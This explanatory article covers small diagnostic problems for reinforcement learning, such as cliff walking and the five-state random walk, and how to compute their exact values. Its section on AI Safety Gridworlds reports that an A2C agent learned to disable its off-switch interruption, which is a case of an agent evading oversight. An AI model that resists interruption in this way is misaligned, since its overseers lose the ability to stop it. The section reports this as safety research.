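# Cliff World and other small diagnostic problems for testing reinforcement learning algorithms

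## Background: value learning and the purpose of small test problems

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Many reinforcement learning algorithms are value learners, which estimate how much future reward follows a state or an action and act on those estimates. Researchers have known for decades that these estimates can grow without limit, settle on wrong numbers, or stay wrong because the agent never tries the action that would correct them.

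A Markov decision process (MDP) is the mathematical model behind nearly all of reinforcement learning. A diagnostic MDP is a small decision problem with a known solution, built to expose one suspected fault in a learning algorithm. One example is Cliff World, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal near a cliff and receives a large penalty if it falls. Cliff World is derived from cliff walking, a textbook exercise.

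### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps after the first one by $\gamma^k$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected sum for an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$.

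*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates these definitions with a corridor of three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ from top to bottom, with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Either exit ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always moves down gets a discounted return of 1 starting from $s_3$, 0.9 from $s_2$ and 0.81 from $s_1$.

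For an agent that flips a coin at every step the answer is less obvious, and the Bellman equation supplies it. The equation ties the value of each state to the values of its neighbors:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big)$$

In the corridor this gives three linear equations: $V_1 = 0.45\,V_2$, $V_2 = 0.45\,V_1 + 0.45\,V_3$ and $V_3 = 0.5 + 0.45\,V_2$. Their only solution is $V_1 \approx 0.17$, $V_2 \approx 0.38$ and $V_3 \approx 0.67$. Small problems appeal mainly because anyone can check numbers like these by hand.

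The best possible policy obeys a similar equation, with a maximum in place of the average over actions:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The action values depend heavily on the discount. At $\gamma = 0$, only one action in the corridor has a nonzero value, the last step out of $s_3$. At $\gamma = 1$, up and down tie in $s_2$ because an agent that goes up can still come back and collect the full reward, so the values don't favor the shorter route.

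### TD(0), SARSA and Q-learning

A learner does not have the transition probabilities. It has experience: in state $s$ the agent took action $a$, received $r$ and landed in $s'$. The simplest temporal-difference (TD) method, TD(0), estimates the state values of a fixed policy from such steps:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

The stepsize $\alpha$ controls how far each update moves the estimate. The quantity in the large parentheses is the TD error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current one. The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ contains an estimate, so the update moves one estimate towards another, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn at every step without waiting for the episode to end, but it also lets an error in one state's estimated value spread to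 other states.

To choose actions, the agent needs action values. SARSA, whose name spells out the sequence $s, a, r, s', a'$, uses the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent will in fact take next. Q-learning uses

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The two rules differ only in the value they use for the next state, so they give different results only when the agent's next action does not have the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates in the corridor are already optimal and the agent moves up from $s_3$ to $s_2$, where down has the value 0.9 and up has 0.729. If it moves down next, both algorithms compute the target $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If it moves up instead, the SARSA target is $0.9 \times 0.729 \approx 0.656$, while the Q-learning target is still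 0.81.

An agent has to explore, even if that means sometimes taking the worse action, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the usual method, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability $1-\epsilon$ and picks an action at random with probability $\epsilon$. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it takes the worse one 5% of the time, because half of the random picks land on the better one.

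SARSA learns the values of the policy that the agent follows, random steps included. Q-learning learns the values of the best policy from data that a more random policy has gathered, which makes it a case of off-policy learning. The Bellman equations for the corridor show where each one ends up:

| State and action | Q-learning | SARSA, $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, up | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$, down | 0.810 | 0.792 |
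| $s_2$, up | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| $s_2$, down | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| $s_3$, up | 0.810 | 0.792 |
| $s_3$, down | 1 | 1 |

Both columns are correct. The SARSA values are lower because an agent that sometimes takes a random action needs longer to get out and occasionally leaves by the wrong exit. To converge to these values, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the stepsize must shrink at a suitable rate. If $\epsilon$ also shrinks slowly to zero, SARSA converges to the Q-learning values. In the corridor, both algorithms prefer down in every state, so the difference in values doesn't affect behavior, but next to a cliff it does.

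Learning of this kind can be slow. Murphy traces Q-learning through the corridor, starting from estimates of zero with a stepsize of 1, and each episode extends the reward's effect back by only one state. After the first episode, only the last step has a nonzero value, 1. The second episode adds a value of 0.9 for moving down from $s_2$, and the third adds 0.81 for moving down from $s_1$.

### Function approximation and DQN

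A table with one entry per state is practical for a problem with three states, but a video game has too many states for one. Larger systems use function approximation, which computes all values from a shared set of parameters $w$, often the weights of a neural network. TD(0) then becomes $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$, where $\delta$ is the TD error and the gradient gives the direction to move the parameters to raise the estimate for $s$.

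When states share weights, updating the estimate for one state can change the estimates for others, and there may be no weights that fit every state. Suppose a single weight sets all the values in the corridor, with $V_w(s_i) = w \cdot i$. An update in $s_3$ that raises its estimate by 0.09 also raises the estimate for $s_1$ by 0.03, although the agent has learned nothing about $s_1$. No single weight fits the true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The weight that gives the correct value for $s_3$ gives $s_1$ a value of 0.33 instead of 0.81.

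The deep Q-network, or DQN, is Q-learning with a neural network and two additions meant to keep it stable. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and each update uses a random sample from it. The network can thus reuse old experience, and the examples in one update no longer come from adjacent moments. The second addition is a target network, an older copy of the value network with weights $\bar{w}$, which computes the learning targets. DQN minimizes

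$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\bar{w}}(s',b) - Q_w(s,a)\big)^2$$

averaged over the sample, and refreshes the copy at intervals. Without the copy, every update to the network would also move the target it is chasing.

The Bellman equation dates from the 1950s. Richard Sutton published TD learning in 1988, Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and SARSA followed in 1994. Leemon Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem on which TD learning diverges, appeared in 1995, so hand-built failure cases are nearly as old as the algorithms. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that new researchers tended to start by replicating the small experiments in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook until DQN became known for its results on Atari games in the mid-2010s. Typical experiments have since become far larger.

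### Why large environments hide faults

In a large environment nobody knows the true values. The natural measure of a value learner is its value error, the average distance between estimated and true values:

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\big(V_w(s) - V_\pi(s)\big)^2$$

where $d(s)$ weights each state, usually by how often the agent visits it. The formula contains $V_\pi$, the very thing the algorithm is trying to find. Researchers can put sampled returns in its place, but those are noisy, so in practice they mostly look at the score.

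An algorithm can score well even when its value estimates are badly wrong. In the doctoral thesis *Improving the reliability of reinforcement learning algorithms through biconjugate Bellman errors*, Patterson (2024) compared Q-learning with two related algorithms on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. All three needed about the same number of steps to reach the goal. But each step gives a reward of −1 and the discount is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100 in magnitude, and the Q-learning estimates went far past that bound. Checking estimates against the bound reveals only gross errors, and would miss an estimate of −60 where the true value is −40.

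A second difficulty is that several things go wrong at once. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known comparison between two algorithms for continuous control, soft actor-critic (SAC) and the older DDPG, on a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah. Over 30 runs, SAC scored lower on average than in the original paper, which had used 5. The SAC code had an option the paper had not mentioned, an opening phase of 10,000 random actions, and switching it on brought the average back up. The runs still varied more than the published ones, and came close to them only when the researchers deliberately kept the best 5 of 30. One software wrapper also seemed to mishandle episodes that ran out of time, which may have lowered DDPG's scores in the original. With better settings, and with the random phase off for both, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Exploration, tuning,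 the choice of runs and a possible bug had all affected the same learning curve, and nobody could have separated their effects by looking at the curve alone.

Large experiments also take a lot of computation. Patterson and colleagues describe it as common to test agents with millions of parameters on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience. Many researchers therefore stop at three or five runs, which is usually too few to distinguish a real difference from luck. Finding a cause takes many more runs because each possible cause needs its own experiment.

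In a problem with only a few states, the true values can be found by solving a handful of equations, the designer can include just one difficulty, and a thousand runs may take seconds.

### Diagnostic, benchmark and challenge environments

Patterson and colleagues classify environments by what the experimenter knows before running the experiment. In a *diagnostic environment*, the experimenter has isolated one issue, either built a problem around it or exaggerated it until its effect shows, and is highly confident of the outcome. For example, to test memory, one might build a small grid in which the agent must remember that it has pressed a button that unlocks a reward. If the result is surprising, the problem is small enough for the experimenter to find out why.

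A *benchmark* is a problem on which previous work has established what good performance looks like, so a poor score is a warning sign. On Mountain Car, a version of SARSA with simple hand-designed features finds a good policy in a dozen or so episodes, while DQN learns much more slowly and settles on a worse one. A new algorithm's results can be compared with these.

A *challenge problem* is one that nobody yet knows how to solve well. Showing that good performance is possible on such a problem can be a result in itself, even without a careful comparison. A challenge problem can later become a benchmark, as the Atari games did. Patterson and colleagues complain about the period in between, when reviewers demand gains on the same games, the gains keep shrinking, and the algorithms start to overfit to those games.

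They also warn against inventing new environments, since a designer who adjusts the problem and the algorithm together may end up with a problem that suits the algorithm. They exempt diagnostic MDPs from this warning. A diagnostic MDP is biased by design, but its designer declares the bias in advance and uses the problem only to test whether an algorithm has a particular fault. The exemption should no longer apply once someone uses scores on such a problem to rank algorithms in general.

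Patterson calls Cliff World "adversarially designed", meaning that the designer knows a weakness of the algorithm and picks a problem that will provoke it. The problem then stays fixed, whereas in much of machine learning an adversarial test involves an attacker who perturbs the inputs, for example by altering the pixels of an image until a classifier mislabels it. In Cliff World the suspected weakness is the squaring of errors, which gives a rare, heavily penalized fall a very large influence on the estimates.

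### Reliability

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem can end differently. The network may start with different random weights, and a few different exploratory steps early on lead to different data. Patterson and colleagues therefore distinguish an algorithm from the agents it produces, much as a biologist distinguishes a subspecies of rat from the individual animals. When they ran 30 agents of one SARSA variant in a simple maze, using a table of values, the best agent performed far better than the worst.

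Reliability describes how small such differences are, but the field has no agreed definition. Patterson proposes calling a learning system reliable in a given environment if the agents it produces "achieve similar performance", whatever the random initialization and the random influences from the environment. An algorithm can therefore be reliable on Mountain Car and unreliable on Cliff World. Read literally, the definition also covers an algorithm that fails in the same way on every run. Elsewhere in the thesis, Patterson asks for agents that consistently perform *well*, which is what most people mean by reliability. Consistency and good performance are separate properties, so a test has to measure both.

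## The textbook cliff-walking problem and what it separates

Cliff walking is a small grid problem on which Q-learning and SARSA learn visibly different routes. It began as Example 6.6 in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Most people now encounter it as *Cliff Walking* in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments.

### The grid

The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode continues after a fall and ends only at the goal. Rewards are not discounted, and moves are deterministic. Gymnasium numbers all 48 cells, but the agent chooses actions in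 only 37 of them, the three upper rows and the start.

The shortest safe route takes 13 steps: one up, eleven to the right and one down. It passes through all ten cells directly above the cliff. Crossing one row higher takes 15 steps, and crossing along the top row takes 17.

### Why Q-learning takes the edge and SARSA a detour

Suppose the agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each of the four actions is equally likely to be picked, so an agent just above the cliff steps off it with probability $0.1/4 = 2.5\%$. Over ten moves from such cells, the chance of at least one fall is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%.

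A single update shows how the two algorithms treat this risk. Suppose the agent has just moved right along the edge into a cell that is 10 steps from the goal, and that its estimates there are already optimal. Right is worth −10, up and left are worth −12 each, and down is worth −113, which is the penalty plus 13 steps from the start. Q-learning takes the maximum, so its target for the move just made is $-1 - 10 = -11$. SARSA uses whichever action the agent takes next. Usually that gives −11 as well, but one time in forty the next action is down and the target is −114. On average the SARSA target is

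$$-1 + 0.925(-10) + 0.025(-12 - 12 - 113) \approx -13.7$$

Q-learning learns a very low value for stepping down, but the maximum never selects that value, so it doesn't affect the estimates for the cells before it. Under SARSA, the risk of a fall lowers the value of entering this cell by about 2.6 points, and slightly more for cells closer to the goal, where a fall loses more progress. Over ten cells that adds up to more than 25 points, while crossing one row higher takes only two extra steps, so the SARSA agent learns to keep away from the edge.

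The preferred route depends on how much the agent explores. The risk of falling along the edge reduces the expected return by approximately $266\epsilon$ points, and the detour's two extra steps reduce it by two points. These losses are equal at $\epsilon \approx 0.0075$, and below that rate the edge is the better route even under SARSA. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same split on a cliff grid with $\epsilon = 0.3$. On the textbook grid, that much exploration would raise the risk of a fall over ten edge cells to 54%.

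The source of the randomness matters too. Gymnasium has an optional slippery version, in which the agent sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose. These slips are part of the environment, so they affect the optimal values, and Q-learning can also learn to avoid the edge. Leaving the option off, as it is by default, separates the two algorithms more clearly.

### Returns during learning and after it

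In the textbook's learning curves, which cover 500 episodes at $\epsilon = 0.1$, SARSA settles at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning at roughly −50. Solving the Bellman equations for agents that follow each route gives similar numbers:

| Route | Expected return, no exploration | Expected return, $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −50 |
| One row higher | −15 | about −21 |
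| Along the top row | −17 | about −22 |

Most of the loss on the edge route comes from falls. The start cell is also next to the cliff, so about 24% of attempts end in a fall. That averages 0.32 falls per episode, a loss of 32 points. The rest comes from the route's 13 steps and the moves wasted on stray steps and failed attempts. The two detours differ by only about 1.5 points, so with a large constant stepsize, noise in the estimates can easily determine which one a SARSA agent takes.

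The table also shows that which algorithm is better depends on the measure. Q-learning earns less than half as much as SARSA while exploring. Once exploration stops, Q-learning's greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, is optimal, while SARSA's path is still two or four steps too long. Each algorithm has learned the values it was designed to learn, but only Q-learning's are for an agent that no longer explores.

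*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes two common ways to avoid the mismatch. Researchers either train a Q-learning agent with random exploration and then evaluate it without any, or reduce $\epsilon$ to zero over several episodes. Both make sense when training in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but for a robot learning on a real ledge, the return during learning matters most.

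Off-policy algorithms do not always produce the better final policy. In the doctoral thesis *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, van Hasselt (2011) compared several algorithms on a small grid without a cliff, where each step gave a reward of +100 or −100 at random. Over 1,000 steps, QV-learning, which learns separate state values and uses them in its targets, had the highest average reward per step, at 5.48. Double Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning with two sets of estimates, averaged 4.78. After those steps, however, the greedy policy from Double Q-learning scored 6.03, against 4.11 for the one from QV-learning. Both differences were statistically significant.

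The results after 10,000 steps differ even more from the cliff pattern. The greedy policy from Expected SARSA, a close relative of SARSA, earned 10.34 per step, while the one from Q-learning earned 1.71. Expected SARSA reached that score with an exploration setting that made its behavior almost completely random. Van Hasselt attributes Q-learning's poor result to overestimation. Noisy rewards cause this problem, but the cliff grid's rewards are fixed and cause little of it.

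### Expected SARSA and G-learning on the cliff

SARSA pays for its caution with noisy targets. In the example above, the target is −11 most of the time and −114 once in forty visits, although nothing about the grid has changed. Expected SARSA replaces the value of the next action with an average over all actions, weighted by their probabilities under the agent's policy:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b|s')\,Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

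Its target in the example is always −13.7. In a deterministic environment this removes all the variance from the update, so the stepsize can be as large as 1.

In *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (2009), van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues compared Expected SARSA with SARSA and Q-learning on the cliff grid, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. They measured the average return over the first 100 episodes, in 50,000 runs, and over the first 100,000 episodes, in 10 runs. Expected SARSA did better than the other two at every stepsize they tried. Its best stepsize over 100 episodes was 1. Over 100,000 episodes, SARSA came close to it only at a stepsize of 0.1. With large stepsizes, SARSA's estimates diverged and its average return over 100,000 episodes fell below its average over the first 100, which a short experiment would have missed.

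Q-learning also did best over 100 episodes with a stepsize somewhat below 1, which is odd because its updates on this grid contain no randomness either. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the agent first finds routes well away from the cliff and then refines them towards the edge. Slower learning would delay this refinement, so the agent would fall less often and owe part of its good score to not having finished learning.

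G-learning avoids the cliff for a different reason. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, designed it to stop an agent from committing early to actions that only look best because of noise. The algorithm works with costs, so lower is better, and adds a penalty for departing from a default policy $\rho$, here a uniformly random one. Its target is

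$$c - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\ln \sum_b \rho(b)\,e^{-\beta G(s',b)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the step and $G$ is the estimated future cost including the penalty. The parameter $\beta$ controls how cheaply the policy can depart from random behavior. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the target averages over random actions. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the algorithm becomes Q-learning.

On the cliff grid used by Fox and colleagues, a normal step gave a reward of −1 and a fall only −5, with a discount of 0.95 and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Q-learning again walked along the edge. Expected SARSA avoided it, and G-learning avoided it even more. Near the cliff, a policy has to rule out moving down, and in G-learning, ruling out one of four actions adds a penalty of at least $\ln(4/3)/\beta$ per step. Fox and colleagues raised $\beta$ by one millionth per iteration, so it reached 0.25 by the end of the 250,000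 iterations they plotted. Even then the minimum penalty was about 1.15, more than the 1 lost on an ordinary step. Away from the cliff, random moves do little harm, so the agent has less to rule out.

The effect is temporary because the penalty shrinks as $\beta$ rises, which makes the edge attractive again. The mild penalty for falling also means that the returns can't be compared with the textbook's. But the experiment does show that a safe route is weak evidence of which algorithm produced it. An Expected SARSA agent avoids the edge because its values include its own random steps, while a G-learning agent avoids it because its updates favor places where acting at random loses little reward. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to compare the learned values with the exact values of the exploring policy, or keep training and see whether the route changes.

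### The same contrast in AI Safety Gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) turned the difference between the two kinds of learning into a safety test. They built a set of small grids, each posing one safety problem, and trained two deep reinforcement learning agents that were recent at the time: Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and A2C, which learns a policy directly from its own current behavior.

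The grid closest to cliff walking is called whisky and gold. The agent loses 1 point per step and gets 50 points for reaching the gold, which ends the episode. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the episode. It then takes its preferred action only 32.5% of the time and each of the other three 22.5% of the time, so in open space it advances an average of one cell every ten steps. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

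Q-learning values the drunk state as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so drinking the whisky appears to gain 5 points with no drawback. SARSA includes the stumbling in its estimate. Leike and colleagues compared standard Rainbow with a version that used the SARSA update. The standard version drank the whisky and earned less, while the SARSA version learned to walk around it. They left out A2C because it does not explore by epsilon-greedy and so has no such exploration rate to change.

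The contrast also depended on how many steps of reward Rainbow used in its targets. Rainbow normally computes them from several consecutive rewards before it bootstraps, and those rewards come from the agent's actual behavior, including random steps. With three-step targets it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so Leike and colleagues cut the number to one. If they had kept a multi-step setting, they could have concluded that Rainbow doesn't have the weakness.

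A2C and Rainbow did differ on other grids. In the off-switch grid, the agent must pass through a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, but it can disable this interruption by detouring to press a button. The designers wanted the agent to leave the button alone. A2C learned to press it and Rainbow did not, so in this grid it was safer to learn about a policy other than the one the agent carries out. Rainbow's result required a small code change so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the action it had proposed.

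In one room of the friend-or-foe grid, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other, so the agent has to be unpredictable. Rainbow relied on exploration for this, learning to walk into a wall until a random exploratory step took it left or right. This worked fairly well until the exploration rate fell close to its final value of 0.01, which left the agent with almost no randomness, so a score taken early in training would not have revealed the problem. A2C can learn a random policy directly and solved the room almost optimally.

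Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C was unstable. Their curves are good evidence of what the agents tend to learn when training goes well, but not of how often it goes badly.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends the whisky test to a wider class of algorithms. It studies agents whose executed actions can differ from the ones they chose, and finds that some common algorithms ignore such changes while others learn to avoid them. In its version, after an agent drinks the whisky, its actions are replaced with random ones 90% of the time, whatever exploration method it uses, so the test also works for algorithms without an epsilon-greedy rate. The new grid is 4 cells wide and 2 high instead of 6 by 3, which makes training easier but also means that agents lose less reward by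 moving randomly. To keep the whisky harmful, the researchers had to bias the random moves away from the goal.

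## Designing a test case and computing its exact answer

Designing a diagnostic MDP begins with a suspected fault, stated precisely enough to identify what the algorithm computes wrongly. One example, which Patterson and colleagues list among the common errors in experiments, is treating an episode that ran out of time as one that really ended. If a time limit stops the agent in state $s'$, the target for the last step should still be $r + \gamma V(s')$, because the agent could have gone on collecting reward from there. A learner with the fault uses $r$ alone. This fault may have lowered DDPG's scores in the Half-Cheetah comparison, but too many other things differed in that experiment to be sure.

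### The five-state random walk

Next, the designer looks for the smallest problem in which the fault can occur, since every additional feature is another possible explanation for a strange result. A mistake about time limits can occur without a choice of actions or a neural network, so the test needs neither. The five-state random walk, Example 6.2 in Sutton and Barto's textbook, is enough. Its states, A to E, form a row. The agent starts at C and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and there is no discounting.

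For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is linear, so a computer can solve it directly. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between non-terminal states and $r$ the vector of expected rewards. Then $v = r + \gamma P v$, which rearranges to

$$v = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r$$

In the walk, $\gamma = 1$, each row of $P$ has ½ for each neighboring nonterminal state, and $r$ is zero except at E, where it is ½ because half of all moves from E earn 1. Each state's value is the average of the values on either side, counting the left exit as 0 and the right exit as 1. The values therefore rise from 0 to 1 in six equal steps, which gives A to E the values 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. Each state's value is also the probability of leaving on the right when starting from that state.

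Each entry of the inverse matrix is the expected discounted number of visits to one state from a given starting state. Starting from C, the agent visits A, B, C, D and E an average of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times, for a total of nine moves on average. Half of the visits to E end at the right exit, which again gives C a value of ½. Checks like this catch programming mistakes such as giving the terminal state a value.

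The inverse always exists when $\gamma < 1$. Without discounting, it exists only if the policy eventually reaches a terminal state from every state. On the cliff grid, a policy that keeps walking into a wall loses one point per step forever, so it has no finite value.

### Turning the walk into a test

To expose the fault, the experimenter has to cut some episodes short. A limit at a fixed number of steps would make the faulty learner's targets depend on the time left as well as on the state, so a random limit is easier to analyze. Suppose the experimenter stops the episode with probability $q$ after every move that stays inside the row. A correct learner bootstraps from the state where it stopped, so its values remain at sixths. The faulty learner's average target is $r + (1-q)V(s')$, as if the problem had a discount factor of $1-q$. It therefore settles at $(I - (1-q)P)^{-1} r$, the chance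 of leaving on the right before time runs out:

| $q$ | A | B | C | D | E | Episodes cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.150 | 0.303 | 0.462 | 0.631 | 0.812 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.146 | 0.258 | 0.428 | 0.692 | 48% |

The middle row shows why designers exaggerate. At $q = 0.01$, the fault lowers the estimate for C by 0.04. With a constant stepsize of 0.1, TD(0)'s estimate for C keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a single run would not reveal the fault. At $q = 0.1$, the error is 0.24 and easy to see. However, the size of the exaggerated effect does not indicate how much the fault matters in ordinary use, where a time limit may stop far fewer episodes.

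The experimenter should write down the expected result before running anything. Patterson and colleagues ask for this because someone who looks at the results first can keep trying measures and environments until the favored algorithm wins. Predictions also help to find bugs. In *Session 1*, a classroom exercise on the walk, students write predictions before running the simulation. Every estimate starts at 0.5, so every TD error before the exit is zero, and the first episode of TD(0) can change only one estimate. With a stepsize of 0.1, either A drops to 0.45 or E rises to 0.55, and any other change means the program is wrong.

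The walk with $q = 0$ is a control without the suspected cause. Both learners should reach sixths there, and if the learner that stops bootstrapping doesn't, time limits are not to blame. The designer also needs a problem that favors that learner. Suppose the walk really ends with probability 0.1 after each move inside the row, with no more reward to collect. The bottom row of the table is now correct, and a learner that bootstraps through every ending still gives C a value of 0.5. This second problem shows whether a proposed fix distinguishes time limits from real endings or only replaces one error with the opposite one. It also tests the learner that stops bootstrapping, which probably has a bug or a bad stepsize if it fails here.

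Only $q$ changes between the rows, so nothing else can explain the difference in values. But one parameter can have several effects. In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, Conserva and Rauber (2022) varied the probability that a grid world replaces the agent's action with a random one. More randomness made it harder to reach a chosen state but made values easier to estimate, because outcomes depended less on the agent's actions. If these two effects canceled out, performance would stay level as randomness rose, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that randomness had no effect.

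### Value iteration and a limit on plausible values

In a problem with choices, the designer usually wants the optimal values, and the maximum in their Bellman equation rules out a single linear solution. Value iteration starts from any estimates and updates every state repeatedly:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big(r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big)$$

Unlike Q-learning, value iteration uses the true transition probabilities, so it has no sampling noise. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting the error by a factor of a million therefore takes at most 132 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,375 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which is little computation on a grid of 48 cells.

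A common mistake is to stop value iteration too early. If the largest change in the last sweep was $\delta$, the remaining error can be as large as $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a change of 0.001 still allows an error of 0.099. To avoid this error, the designer can take the greedy policy from value iteration and solve the linear equations for its values. If no single change of action improves on those values, the policy is optimal. The designer can also use linear programming. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) notes that, for a given discount factor, linear programming and value iteration both run in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

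Even without solving the problem, the designer knows a limit on its values. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in magnitude, then

$$|V(s)| \le R_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

An estimate beyond this limit must be wrong, so checking estimates against it is an easy way to detect possible divergence. When values are stored in a table, each update of TD(0), SARSA or Q-learning takes a weighted average of the old estimate and the target. If the estimates start inside the limit and the stepsize is at most 1, both quantities stay inside, so crossing the limit indicates a bug. With function approximation, shared weights can push an estimate past the limit temporarily, so a crossing is only a warning of divergence, in which the estimates keep growing. Without discounting, the formula gives no limit, and even estimates in a table can diverge, as SARSA's did in the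 cliff experiments of van Seijen and colleagues.

As on Mountain Car, the alarm detects only large errors. On the textbook cliff grid with a discount of 0.9, the limit is 1,000, and an agent that keeps stepping from the start into the cliff has a value of −1,000. But the optimal value of the start is about −7.5, so an estimate could be a hundred times too large in magnitude without crossing the limit. The designer can narrow the range by running value iteration again with a minimum instead of the maximum. This gives the lowest value any policy can have in each state, and all correct values lie between the two results.

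### Two recent cliff grids

Designers still adapt the cliff grid because they can change one part and solve the new problem exactly. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) gave the grid an adjustable slip probability $c$ to test how well an agent trained at one slip probability can estimate values for others. Their method extrapolates the rewards and transitions linearly from the training setting, and they had already proved that the error should grow with the square of the distance from that setting.

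Chapman and colleagues used a grid with 5 rows and 6 columns, a discount of 0.9, and training at $c = 0.1$. A fall ended the episode. To make straight-line approximations inaccurate, they made the rewards depend on $c$ as well. In one version, the reward was $-100/c$ for a fall and $1/c^2$ for reaching the goal. The penalty for a fall is 1,000 at $c = 0.1$, and the tangent line there predicts a penalty of 0 at $c = 0.2$, where the true penalty is 500. Close to $c = 0.1$ the error is small, and it roughly quadruples when the distance from 0.1 doubles.

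Chapman and colleagues solved the true and the approximate equations by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. The error in the action values followed the predicted square law for both sets of rewards they tried. They needed exact solutions because noise from training would have hidden the tiny errors near the training setting. One weakness of the design is that changing $c$ alters both the slipping and the rewards, so the result doesn't show how much each contributes to the error. A version with fixed rewards would separate the two effects.

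*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, October 2026) uses a grid that makes the test conditions hard to tell from the training conditions. The grid is meant to expose a weakness of learners that predict how an environment behaves and then plan with the prediction. A prediction can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad decision. Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictor on the quality of the resulting policy.

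Zhao and colleagues used a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, on which the agent loses 1 point for each step and 50 for a fall. The weather is either clear everywhere or icy in one region: the west, middle or east. Ice makes the agent more likely to slip in some of six cells near the cliff. The learner sees only noisy weather measurements. Clear weather and ice in the middle produce measurements from the same distribution, but in training clear weather is 15 times as common as ice in any one region. In the test, the middle is always icy. Zhao and colleagues computed the best possible value for the true weather by linear programming and measured regret, the amount by which the value of a learner's policy falls short of it.

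If measurements are identical in icy and clear weather, no learner can recognize the ice, so the test measures only how a learner acts under uncertainty. One in 16 training cases from these two kinds of weather has ice. Ignoring discounting and falls in clear weather, a two-step detour is worthwhile only if ice adds at least roughly 0.6 falls per crossing. In an earlier configuration with 10 random seeds, the learner that minimized prediction error had an average regret of 14.75. A decision-focused version that merged the 48 states into 6 groups averaged 7.21 and did better on every seed. Versions without grouping ranged from 9.53 to 14.14, so how a method computes its gradients also mattered a great deal.

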